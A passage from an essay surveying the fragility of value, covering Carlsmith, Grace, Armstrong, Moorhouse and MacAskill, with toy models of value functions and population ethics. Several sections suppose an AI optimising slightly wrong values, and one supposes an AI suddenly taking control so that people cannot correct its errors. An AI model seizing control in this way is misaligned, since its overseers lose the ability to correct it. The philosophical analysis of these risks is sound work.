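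This last step is more secure than the one before it. An agent has no reason to pursue something it neither values nor finds useful. The claim that the resulting futures are almost worthless depends on how readers react to the examples, and reactions vary. Some of Carlsmith's friends hold moral views on which endless repetition or a life of simulated experience would be fine. He dislikes simulated lives, but would still give up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips, the standard example of something worthless an AI might maximise. In his view, the blissful universe has lost a good deal of value, but not nearly all of it.

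### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, objects that in each of Yudkowsky's examples someone has tried to write down human values and left one out completely. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. Software that learns from photographs makes subtler mistakes, and hardly ever produces a face with no nose. Grace expects an AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples to come much closer to it than one that followed a written definition. The AI that learned from examples might create a wonderful world, though not the best one people could design.

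She also points out that people already live among agents whose aims differ from broad human values. Most individuals differ a little, a few differ a lot, and companies and political movements have their own aims. Law and social pressure usually stop these differences from causing ruin. An AI with imperfect values might likewise enter the world as one influence among many. The outcome would then depend on whether people can correct its errors faster than its influence grows.

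The comparison with faces has a weakness, because software that generates a face produces a typical example, while an optimiser looks for an extreme one. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they can get noise and meaningless patterns. A system might likewise describe ordinary good lives accurately and still give its highest score to something terrible. Grace's reply is therefore more convincing for systems that imitate good examples than for those that search for the best possible one.

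What counts as a slight error is also unclear. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of a stray minus sign in front of a correct description of human values. The sign changes the description by about one bit, yet an AI that optimised the result would produce the worst possible outcome. Usually, though, small changes have small effects. Suppose the discomfort in a room is the square of the difference between its temperature and 20 degrees. A thermostat set to 20.1 degrees that keeps the room at exactly that temperature causes a discomfort of only 0.01.

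The minus sign is a small error when measured in bits, but most people would call it enormous. Two outcomes that an AI represents as nearly identical may also seem very different to a person. The broader thesis has no definite meaning until someone specifies which changes count as slight.

### When the balance between values is wrong

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem about planners and rewards, argues that a wide range of mixtures of human values would be adequate, even though they would lead to very different futures. He imagines an AI that maximises

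qP + (1 − q)H,

where P measures how well people's preferences are satisfied, H measures their pleasure, and q is the weight on preferences. With q near 0, people would be happy but would have no say in anything. With q near 1, they might get everything they chose and still be miserable. Armstrong thinks that any q from 5 to 95 per cent would avoid both disasters, and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to adjust q within that range.

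He reasons that people's preferences are partly undefined and contradict one another, and that people mind losses more than they welcome gains. Their overall preference may therefore resemble a smooth minimum, a function that depends mostly on whichever value is least satisfied but also rises somewhat when the others improve.

A small invented case can test how wide the adequate range is. Suppose a share x of resources goes to satisfying preferences and the rest to pleasure, producing preference satisfaction P = √x and pleasure H = √(1 − x). Let the true value be their harmonic mean, 2PH/(P + H), which is a simple smooth minimum. It is highest when the two goods get equal resources, and zero if either gets nothing. Now suppose a system gives preferences too little weight. It might add the two goods, as in Armstrong's formula, or maximise a weighted harmonic mean, 1/(q/P + (1 − q)/H).

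| Weight on preferences (50% is correct) | Share of best value if the system adds the goods | Share of best value if it uses the weighted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 55% | 92% |
| 5% | 14% | 72% |
| 1% | 3% | 49% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A system that, like people, gives priority to the worst-off value can get the weights badly wrong and still do well. A system that adds the values together does much worse, because it will sacrifice most of one for a little more of the other. At a weight of 5 per cent, the edge of Armstrong's range, it captures only 14 per cent of the value of the best outcome. His conclusion therefore holds only if the AI combines values roughly as people do, and he did suggest that it might be better to maximise a smooth minimum than a sum. In the bottom row, a system that leaves out one of the two values captures nothing, which supports Yudkowsky's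 view.

A critic asked Armstrong why giving preference satisfaction a weight of 5 per cent should be safe if a weight near zero is a disaster. If preference satisfaction is the correct standard, and cutting its weight from 100 to 5 per cent halves the value of the future, the loss would be as bad as a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Armstrong answered that human preferences are too vague for any single weight q to be correct, and he accepted that his case for the exact range was imprecise. His answer works if people's idealised preferences would still be vague after reflection, but not if reflection would settle on a definite balance or if what is good doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

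### How much depends on extreme optimisation and on a single optimiser

If an AI's values are nothing like ours, even mild optimisation is enough to lose almost everything we value. A paperclip maximiser that optimises only mildly still has no reason to make anything people care about. Mild optimisation is not enough to cause such a loss if the AI's values closely resemble ours, because they lead to much the same actions as ours in ordinary situations and to different ones only in extreme situations.

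Carlsmith quotes an analogy by the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any of the lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, Alexander suggests, the first view would lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the second to people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

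Carlsmith considers this extremal form of Goodhart's law the best formal argument for fragility he knows of. If the wrong values and the right ones stop being correlated at the extremes, a world that is perfect by the wrong values should be about as good, on average, as a random arrangement of matter. He warns that the argument is far from conclusive, because nobody has said enough about when and why the correlation breaks down. It also has less force for anyone who doesn't mind a random arrangement of matter, such as a strict negative utilitarian, who would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips because paperclips cannot suffer.

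The thesis does not require a single optimiser. If several AIs that want paperclips, staples and drawing pins divide the universe between them, they may trade peacefully and still make nothing of value to people. Carlsmith uses this example against those who are reassured by the prospect of many powerful AIs instead of one. Dividing power helps if some of those who hold it have good values, or if people keep enough of it to correct mistakes. Grace's hope that people will fix an AI's errors over time depends on people keeping that power, which a single AI could prevent by suddenly taking control.

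### Whether other people are dangerous in the same way

*An even deeper atheism* applies the extremal argument to differences between human beings. The argument sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ, so if small differences are enough under extreme optimisation, a future optimised for a neighbour's values should look almost worthless too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians about a great deal. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Classical utilitarians could even disagree among themselves over slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure. Selfish people differ more simply, because each wants good things for themselves.

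Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people can trust only their present selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks plenty of people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one filled with paperclips. But he argues that anyone who fears an AI's slightly different values needs to explain why another person's are safer.

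The usual explanation is that people would reach similar values if they reflected. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Yudkowsky has argued that the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct goals in the same way, so minds that reflect on their goals can end up with very different ones. If that is why an AI's reflection could go wrong, the same worry applies to human reflection. People share genes, bodies and much of their upbringing, but Carlsmith thinks nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

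In a later essay he separates two claims. One is that people with slightly different psychologies would still have different values after reflection. The other is that slightly different reflective values lead to very different futures under strong optimisation. Ordinary human differences are dangerous in this way only if both are true. He doubts the first, at least for small variations on one person. When he imagines the futures that various other people would create after reflection, he would not be surprised if they were pretty great by his own standards.

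People's selfish desires might saturate, meaning that extra resources would eventually add little to them and more impartial values would decide how to use the rest. Carlsmith regards this as another convenient guess. He also asks why developers could not make an AI's values saturate too, if saturation makes differences between human values safe.

Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the idea that people are safe from one another because power is divided. Nobody knows what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, and laws and institutions exist partly to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Much of the apparent danger may therefore come from assuming that an agent, human or artificial, has unlimited control. He does not think this removes the problem, because AI could upset the existing balance of power, and because a balance among agents who are all indifferent to human welfare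 would not protect people. People with good values still need enough power to defend what they care about.

People can also care about whether others get what they value. If Alice wants Bob to have what he would want on reflection, then a future optimised for her values will contain at least some of what he values, even if they disagree about everything else. In the later essay, Carlsmith suggests that a modest amount of this niceness could make value fragility false for a pair of agents, especially if each could be satisfied with limited resources. It would help less if Bob's values required most of the universe, or if Alice had many stronger aims. An advantage of this reply over convergence is that people don't need to agree about what is good, as long as they care about each other's aims as well as their own.

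### What trade and population growth show

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that ordinary life is evidence against fearing other people's values. If adding powerful agents with different values made everyone else worse off, population growth would be bad for existing people. Yet he doubted that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though he would have a larger share of the power. More people means more innovation and trade, so a person's income can rise while their share of the world's wealth falls. He applied the same reasoning to a world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90 per cent of them AIs, but made an exception for AIs that were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or naturally inclined to unite against people.

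Steven Byrnes replied that this misses Carlsmith's argument, which is about what would happen if Alice became dictator of the universe and rearranged the galaxies to suit herself. In everyday life, Byrnes said, Alice's choices rarely make Bob worse off, and nearly everyone agrees on basics such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that most people care about others for their own sake. He guessed that about 1 per cent lack this concern and already do considerable damage, and he dreaded a world where 90 per cent lacked it.

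Barnett answered that people cooperate mostly out of self-interest. Bakers sell bread to earn a living, and even a completely selfish person usually gains from obeying the law and keeping a good reputation. Barnett considered everyday conflicts relevant because Carlsmith himself had raised human selfishness. Byrnes agreed that bakers work mainly for money, but thought that an economy would collapse if nearly everyone committed fraud whenever they could get away with it.

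Barnett's examples refute the claim that agents with different values are always harmful, but not the thesis about extreme optimisation, because in each example the other agents need something from their neighbours or face some penalty for taking it. An agent that could take whatever it wanted would have neither reason to trade. Barnett was also asking what is good for a person alive today. That person might become richer and live longer as the population grows, even while civilisation moves towards a future that captures a tiny share of the best feasible value, so growing prosperity would be poor evidence about that share.

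### Whether the argument applies to every kind of change

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They argue that developers cannot predict from training what an AI will want once it is powerful, much as an observer of natural selection could not have predicted that humans would invent sucralose. They also argue that few of the minds that training might produce would want a future full of happy, free people. Such a future seems natural to humans, but an AI might find it as arbitrary as a rule that every home must contain a prime number of stones.

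On the day the book appeared, the economist Robin Hanson objected in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the same argument applies to human descendants. They will also change through selection and learning, so they too should end up joyless and ready to kill anyone weaker. Some people told him that AI is different because it will change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replied that human culture also changes quickly and makes people's desires quite flexible. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence an AI only at the beginning. People might instead have a long time to reward good behaviour and respond to bad.

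A commenter on Hanson's post answered with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will break it, but a skilled engineer can change the blueprint and improve the engine. Similarly, descendants can safely change if they judge well what to change. This matches the original thesis that a future must inherit human metamorals as well as morals. The analogy only partly answers Hanson, because much cultural change happens without anyone choosing it. If undirected change destroys value, centuries of cultural drift could destroy it without AI.

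Even if good values are rare among possible values, developers won't necessarily miss them. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but a person who aims can still hit it. The alignment researcher Max Harms agrees in *Max Harms's Shortform* that the number of possible values is not a good argument unless developers also have only weak means of steering an AI towards the right ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether alien motives must lead to disaster. If today's systems already have strange drives and still behave well in many unfamiliar situations, strangeness and safety may be compatible, although a strange mind will be harder to predict.

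### What it means that models already understand human values

Since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, some writers have argued that human values are easier to specify than Yudkowsky feared. A language model can judge everyday moral situations about as well as a thoughtful person, and small changes of wording seldom alter its answers. Developers might therefore use its judgements as a target instead of writing one themselves. One reply is that a system can understand what people value without pursuing it. Yudkowsky's institute expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values well, and worried about what it would pursue.

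Even if developers could make an AI pursue a learned target, the quality of today's models is mainly evidence of how close that target would be to human values. It does not establish how much value would be lost if the target were slightly wrong. In the numerical case, better learning might raise the weight on preferences from 1 to 20 per cent, but each row's shares would stay the same. Learning from examples makes some errors less likely than others. Human writing contains many complaints about boredom, so a model trained on a large amount of it is unlikely to learn a target that leaves boredom out.

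A model that learns its values from people could more easily miss a value they have neglected than one they already recognise. If nearly everyone in the training data treated digital minds as mere software, a model that represented their views perfectly would do the same. A developer who tested the model against human judgements would find no error, even though people might have judged differently after reflection.

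## How the shape of the value function sets the size of the loss

If nearly everyone neglects a value, a society can lack it without anyone complaining. How much is lost depends on the value function, the rule that scores how good a whole future is with a single number. Losing one good might remove a few per cent of the value under one function and nearly all of it under another. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the main kinds of function and conclude that, under most plausible ones, only a narrow range of futures would reach even half of the achievable value.

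### The view that utopia is easy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against a position they call easygoing liberalism, which wants people to be able to live as they choose and doesn't much mind what they choose. On this view, common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy and free inhabitants, would be at least mostly great. An easygoing liberal can still think badly of the present world. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person whose life is satisfying apart from severe chronic pain. Her life is far from ideal, but a cure would immediately bring it close. Material abundance might do the same for humanity.

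Their first reply is that, since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs for this, not a lack of resources, so wealth alone might not have fixed it. They think the present is also a moral catastrophe. The philosopher Evan Williams has written about the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe, but Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame. Religious conservatives, opponents of abortion, environmentalists and socialists all judge today's world to be deeply flawed, for different reasons. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, and their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing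 over recent centuries.

This history is weaker evidence about common-sense utopia than about the present. Slaves did not have the lives they wanted, and factory-farmed animals suffer, but common-sense utopia by definition contains almost no such wrongs. Any flaws that could remain would leave people content, and historians find little evidence of such flaws because contented people rarely complain. The case against easygoing liberalism therefore relies mainly on imagined examples.

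### Errors that contented people could make

A society might lose value by having too many or too few people. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, has several rules for judging this. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, wellbeing adds value only above some threshold, and any shortfall below it subtracts value. Suppose a society can support either 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each or 100 people with a wellbeing of 60 each, and everyone would be glad to be alive in either case. On the total view, the larger population is better, by 10,000 to 6,000. With a critical level of 8, the smaller population is better, by 5,200 to 2,000. Whichever the society picks, it loses at least 40 per cent of the achievable value on one of the two views.

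The length of lives matters as well. A society might create vast numbers of digital minds, run each for a single task and then shut it down. Even if the minds were happy throughout, a critical-level view could rate this future as worse than an empty one, because no life would contain enough good to pass the threshold.

A society could make opposite mistakes about digital minds. If humans own them, shutting them down or heavily altering them might amount to death on an enormous scale. If they get full rights, including the vote, and multiply faster than humans, they will soon form the majority and control society. Someone who thinks that human values have a special importance might then consider nearly all value lost. Decision-makers could go wrong because they hold mistaken moral beliefs, or hold the right ones but don't care enough to act on them. They could also believe something false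 but convenient, such as that digital minds are mere tools, and be encouraged in that belief by AI advisers whose training was biased.

Theories of wellbeing raise a similar problem. Hedonists think only conscious experience makes a life go well. Others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and others still think what matters is getting what one wants. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education make people better off on all three. Their implications would differ in a civilisation that could design minds. It might fill the future with beings that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, which would be close to ideal for a hedonist and close to worthless for someone who values achievement and friendship. The hedonist would also see a future of rich, striving human lives as close to worthless, while the other person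 would see it as close to ideal.

The first settlers of other star systems may control almost all the resources humanity will ever have. If the law lets people keep whatever they reach first, a few of the greediest settlers might end up with most of these resources. An equal division with little trade would give large shares to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, while anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider this a huge waste.

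Time preference could also lose a lot of value. In an example adapted from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people in 2100 can make the next year better by one unit, but doing so makes every year from 2300 onwards worse by half a unit, for a million years. If they give each successive year 2 per cent less weight than the one before, the future loss counts for only about 0.44 units, so they make the trade. Without discounting, the loss is about half a million units.

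Moorhouse and MacAskill list further possibilities, including a ban on the most valuable goods, too little diversity, and a first powerful generation that locks in its unreflective values. They stress that often no choice is good on every reasonable view. But the full list makes the danger look greater than it is on any single view. A hedonist has no reason to worry that the future will lack friendship, and someone who holds the total view sees no loss in ignoring a critical level. The size of the loss depends on how many of these errors are serious on a given view, and how they combine.

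### Multiplying the factors

A single error can ruin a future if value is a product of several factors. Happiness, autonomy and diversity might multiply together, for example, in which case a world of happy, free clones would fall far short of the best possible world. Moorhouse and MacAskill give six scores, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, whose average is 0.78 but whose product is 0.021.

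In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages ½, so the average future is worth (½)ᴺ. With five factors, that is about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. They take the 99.9th percentile, worth about 0.48, as the best feasible future in this model. The average future therefore has about 6.5 per cent of the best future's value, and about 1.6 per cent of futures have at least half of it. Their formal definition uses the stricter 99.99th percentile, worth about 0.64. By that standard, the average future has 4.9 per cent of the best future's value, and 0.6 per cent of futures have at least half.

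The table below changes one assumption at a time to show which matter most. The average and the percentile in the first row come from Moorhouse and MacAskill, and the other figures are separate calculations.

| Assumption | Average value | Value at the 99.9th percentile | Share of the best that the average future captures | Futures worth at least half the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
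| Two factors | 0.25 | 0.96 | 26% | 17% |
| Ten factors | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Five perfectly correlated factors | 0.17 | 0.995 | 17% | 13% |
| Five independent factors from 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 34% | 14% |
| Five independent factors from 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 68% | 98% |
| Five independent factors from 0 to 1, averaged instead of multiplied | 0.50 | 0.87 | 58% | 69% |

Some correlation between the factors is likely, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better choices about space too. But even perfect correlation raises the average share only to about 17 per cent. The size of the loss in this model depends more on how low the factors can plausibly fall. If no factor can fall below 0.8, the average future captures about two thirds of the value of the best, and almost every future is mostly great. If the floor is 0.5, the average share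 is only about a third.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two comparisons in support of multiplication. The first is individual wealth, which is distributed roughly as one would expect if many contributing factors multiplied together. The second is a person whose life goes well in every respect except for severe depression or chronic pain, and whose wellbeing may be nearer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. This case fits a factor with a floor above zero better than one that can reach zero, because the person ends up in the middle of the range. The total view is a clearer case of multiplication. It values a population at its size times its average wellbeing, so a vast population of beings that feel nothing is worth nothing.

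The model also cannot represent futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive factors is positive. Allowing negative factors would not solve this, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they do not think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

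The omission could change the answer a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of futures each contain as much bad as each of the others contains good. If good and bad count equally, the average value falls by a fifth. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively gives bads such as suffering between four and ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. With a weight of four, the average would fall by half, and with a weight of ten, it would fall slightly below zero. However, MacAskill expects future people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods.

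Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why utopia looks easier to reach than this. People tend to believe that one more achievement would make their lives nearly ideal, and once they have it they notice what is still missing. A civilisation that settled into common-sense utopia might likewise see how much further it could go. However, people who reset their expectations like this would find fault with even the best future, so their dissatisfaction would be poor evidence of a real shortfall. It's also possible that nobody would be dissatisfied, because people could engineer their own preferences and their children's to suit a mediocre world.

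### When value grows with resources

We can estimate the loss more systematically by asking how the best achievable value grows as a civilisation gains resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (perhaps less than 1 per cent) given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. On an easygoing view, such futures are fairly likely even under these conditions.

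On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value that can be achieved. The total view of population ethics is the standard example. Each large region of space contributes to the total independently of the others, so the share of possible value captured is the fraction of resources that people use, multiplied by their average efficiency relative to the best use. Using half of the resources at 10 per cent efficiency would capture 5 per cent of the possible value. A mostly-great future requires both the fraction used and the average efficiency to exceed half.

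On a linear view, capturing most of the possible value requires using most of the available resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within the reach of humanity. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would capture about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, assuming that nobody else put the other galaxies to excellent use. Common-sense utopia occupies one of roughly 10²² star systems, so its share is tiny however well its inhabitants live.

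Efficiency may be just as hard to achieve. If regions contribute independently, then some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed, meaning a few uses of resources are far better than almost all the others. They point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat tails, and some health programmes achieve far more per dollar than most.

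The evidence about experiences themselves is thinner. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky valued a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy at ten years of life or more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both exaggerated. They also cite a preliminary survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Those ratings rely on memory, and an experience can be twice as intense without being twice as valuable. Human experiences may also be a poor guide to what very different minds could feel, so the peak could be much higher, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

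Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty alone is enough, because giving any weight to a fat-tailed distribution makes the average of the possibilities fat-tailed too. That is true of the average, but it does not show that most value is probably lost. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the best use of resources is 1.25 times as good as a typical one, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1,000 times as good. If a typical use is worth 1 in either case, the best use is worth about 101 on average, and a typical use captures about 1 per cent of that. But in the more likely case a typical use captures 80 per cent of the best, and the average share, weighted by probability, is 72 per cent. Uncertainty about fat tails is therefore a strong reason to look for the best uses of resources, but weaker evidence that ordinary uses fall far short.

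Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss two other shapes without a ceiling only briefly. In the first, value grows faster than resources. They find this very implausible, partly because it would favour accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. In the second, value grows more slowly than resources but without limit. They set this aside as less plausible and fussier than a view with a ceiling.

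That second dismissal may be too quick, at least about scale. Suppose value is log(1 + s), where s is the number of star systems that people put to excellent use. One such system would achieve only 1.4 per cent of the value of 10²² systems, but a civilisation that filled a single average galaxy, with about 5 × 10¹¹ stars, would achieve 53 per cent. It would be mostly great even with nearly all of the universe left empty. If value were linear in s, the same civilisation would achieve only one part in 20 billion. The logarithmic result depends on using a star system as the unit and on counting only what humanity adds.

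### When value has a ceiling

Many people distrust linear views because, on these views, a slim chance of a vast civilisation is better than a guaranteed utopia around one star. One way to avoid this is to hold that value has an upper limit. How easygoing the resulting view is depends on what the limit applies to.

The most natural way to bound the value function is to limit the value of the whole universe, but a smooth function of this kind would probably still be almost linear in humanity's contribution. The universe is probably far larger than the part people can see, and it may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, so humanity would add only a tiny amount to a large existing total.

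For instance, let the value of the universe be x/(x + 0.01), where x is the total amount of good, and suppose that humanity can add at most one unit. If humanity is alone and adds half a unit, it achieves 99 per cent of the difference it could have made. If aliens already supply a million units, the same half unit achieves barely more than 50 per cent, so the view is linear in practice. With a function like this, the size of the loss oddly depends on how many aliens exist too far away for any telescope to detect.

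One way to avoid this is to apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes. But doing so can mean preferring the worse prospect for the universe as a whole. Suppose everything outside humanity's control is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Plan A adds 5 in both cases, for a total of 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 in the first case and takes away 4 in the second, for a total of 16 or 6. Plan B is the better prospect for the universe, since its equally likely totals are 6 and 16 instead of 5 and 15. But someone who thinks a contribution of 16 is hardly better than one of 5 will choose Plan A, to avoid the risk of making things worse.

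Even someone who accepts this must decide how to combine good and bad. One method applies the limit to goods and bads separately and then adds the results. The other subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the limit to what remains. If v is the limited function, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad, the two formulas are:

- separate: v(g) + v(−b)
- joint: v(g − b)

A simple choice of function is v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which always lies between −1 and 1. A future with ten units of good and one of bad is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, on the separate method and 9/10 on the joint method. A future with five units of good and nothing bad is worth about 0.83 on both, so it ranks above the first future on the separate method but below it on the joint method.

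The disagreement becomes extreme in a large civilisation. In the next table, one unit is one star system's worth of good or bad, so common-sense utopia is worth exactly 0.5.

| Good systems | Bad systems | Separate method | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²² | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 10²¹ | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 10²² | 0.00 | 0.00 |
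| 10²² + 1 | 10²² | 0.00 | 0.50 |

On the separate method, the value of goods is already close to its limit, so more good systems cannot compensate for bad ones. One bad system among 10²² halves the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's wealth at $400 trillion, and the same fraction of that would be about four millionths of a cent. They also doubt that there is any floor on how bad things can get. With a floor, a small amount of good could outweigh any amount of further suffering in a world already full of it. Without a floor, if each bad system subtracts a full unit, two bad systems make the future worth about −1, which is as far below extinction as the best future is above it. Such a view is easy to satisfy on goods, but it requires a civilisation almost entirely free of bads.

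The joint method is easygoing, because a future in which one system in eleven is bad still counts as near-best. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to what they call scale tipping, which appears in the last two rows. When good and bad are balanced across the universe, the future is only as valuable as extinction, but adding a single common-sense utopia raises its value halfway to that of the best future. They find it hard to believe that such a small change in proportion could matter so much.

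They also point out that a joint view without a floor may favour extinction. Suppose the likely future is worth 0.8 and the worst is worth −10,000. A one-in-1,000 chance of the worst makes the expected value about −9.2, so an empty world would be better. Extinction might not be better, however, if aliens would then settle the same region and do worse.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are few and implausible. They are right that the joint method has strange consequences, but so does a view on which one bad star system outweighs half the good in 10²² others. If both have consequences that most people would reject, how someone ranks their plausibility depends on which consequence they find harder to accept. Counting fussy and easygoing views would not settle the question either, since anyone can invent more of both.

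*No Easy Eutopia* does not discuss at least one alternative, which is to judge a civilisation mainly by its proportion of good to bad, for example by multiplying (g − b)/(g + b) by a bounded function of its size. One bad system among 10²² would then make almost no difference, and neither would one extra good system in a balanced universe. This view is easygoing and avoids both problems in the table, but adding a region that contains more good than bad could make a nearly perfect civilisation worse, because it would lower the proportion. An easygoing view therefore need not depend on scale tipping, though it may imply that adding something good on balance does not always help.

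### Variety and futures that nobody can rank

All of these views assume that any two futures can be ranked. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a very substantive assumption and leave its effects for later work. The assumption probably makes the target look narrower. On a linear view with a complete ranking, one arrangement of matter will almost certainly be at least slightly better than every other, and the best future consists of copies of it. If a contemplative civilisation and an adventurous one can't be ranked against each other, many kinds of future may be unsurpassed, and a society could reach one of them without aiming at any in particular. Its share of the best feasible value might then have no definite size, so a critic who rejects complete rankings has reason to doubt that the question of how much value is lost has a definite answer.

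MacAskill has since come to doubt that the best future would consist of endless copies. According to Forethought, nearly all existing impartial theories of population ethics would recommend finding the most efficient kind of life and producing it as many times as possible. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill proposes a theory that gives weight to variety, in which each further experience of a similar type adds less value, up to a limit. He does not ask readers to accept the theory outright, and he finds some of its verdicts on very bad worlds hard to accept.

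This theory could make the target wider or narrower. Free people with different temperaments and cultures produce variety without planning to, so a large version of common-sense utopia would do better on this theory than on one that rewards copies of a single experience. But if human minds cannot have most of the valuable types of experience, human variety would cover only a small part of the range. The result would depend on how many types there are and how alike two experiences must be to count as the same type. MacAskill chose the theory's structure to match moral intuitions, so these quantities cannot be measured empirically.

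Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to any attempt to calculate which future is best. Like John Stuart Mill, it argues that people learn which lives are worth living by trying them, so a theorist cannot know the answer in advance, and variety matters mainly because it lets people make discoveries. The paper also identifies a dilemma about suffering that resembles the one facing views that put a ceiling on value. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion, but if it does not, tiny probabilities of immense suffering dominate every decision.

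If Mill is right that nobody can yet know what the best lives are like, Moorhouse and MacAskill cannot be sure that common-sense utopia captures only a small share of the achievable value, nor can easygoing liberals be sure that it captures most of it. His argument also gives common-sense utopia an advantage that a static list of its goods leaves out. Its inhabitants are free to experiment, so they could find better ways to live, though they might not adopt them.

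People can accept that the best futures are rare without aiming straight for them. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael agreed that most plausible views are fussy but preferred to aim for very good futures that are easier to reach and likely to last. He argued that if people will probably miss the narrow target, they should want an approach that brings reliable improvements along the way. Moorhouse replied that a strategy chosen only to maximise the chance of a great future might be a bad one, for example if it meant concentrating power and hoping that the powerful chose well. He hoped that the two approaches would recommend similar actions in practice. Rafael cited the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

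## Whether reflection would bring people to the same values

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people could reach a mostly-great future even if such futures are rare among the possible ones, just as aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. People would have to work out what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If reflection leads most people to that point, serving their present preferences loses value only until they have reflected for long enough. But if reflection leads people to values that differ from one another's, even a civilisation of careful thinkers could lose most of the achievable value, by the standards of nearly everyone in it.

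### What idealisation is for

A philosopher who thinks Maria is making a mistake at her fortieth clip can appeal to what a better-informed Maria would want, rather than to a standard she has never accepted. On a full-information account, as Norlin (1995) summarises it, a person's good is roughly what she would choose for herself if she could fully grasp, in thought and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life could go. Peter Railton is one of the best-known defenders of this approach. The informed self is called an "ideal advisor". Maria's advisor may not be tired, so what counts is what the advisor would want for Maria, the tired nurse.

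David Lewis (2009) applied the idea to value in general. His *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper from a 1989 symposium, defines a value as anything of the right kind that we would tend to value in ideal conditions. He added that this leaves open which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. At the same symposium, Smith (1989) proposed a related theory of moral rightness.

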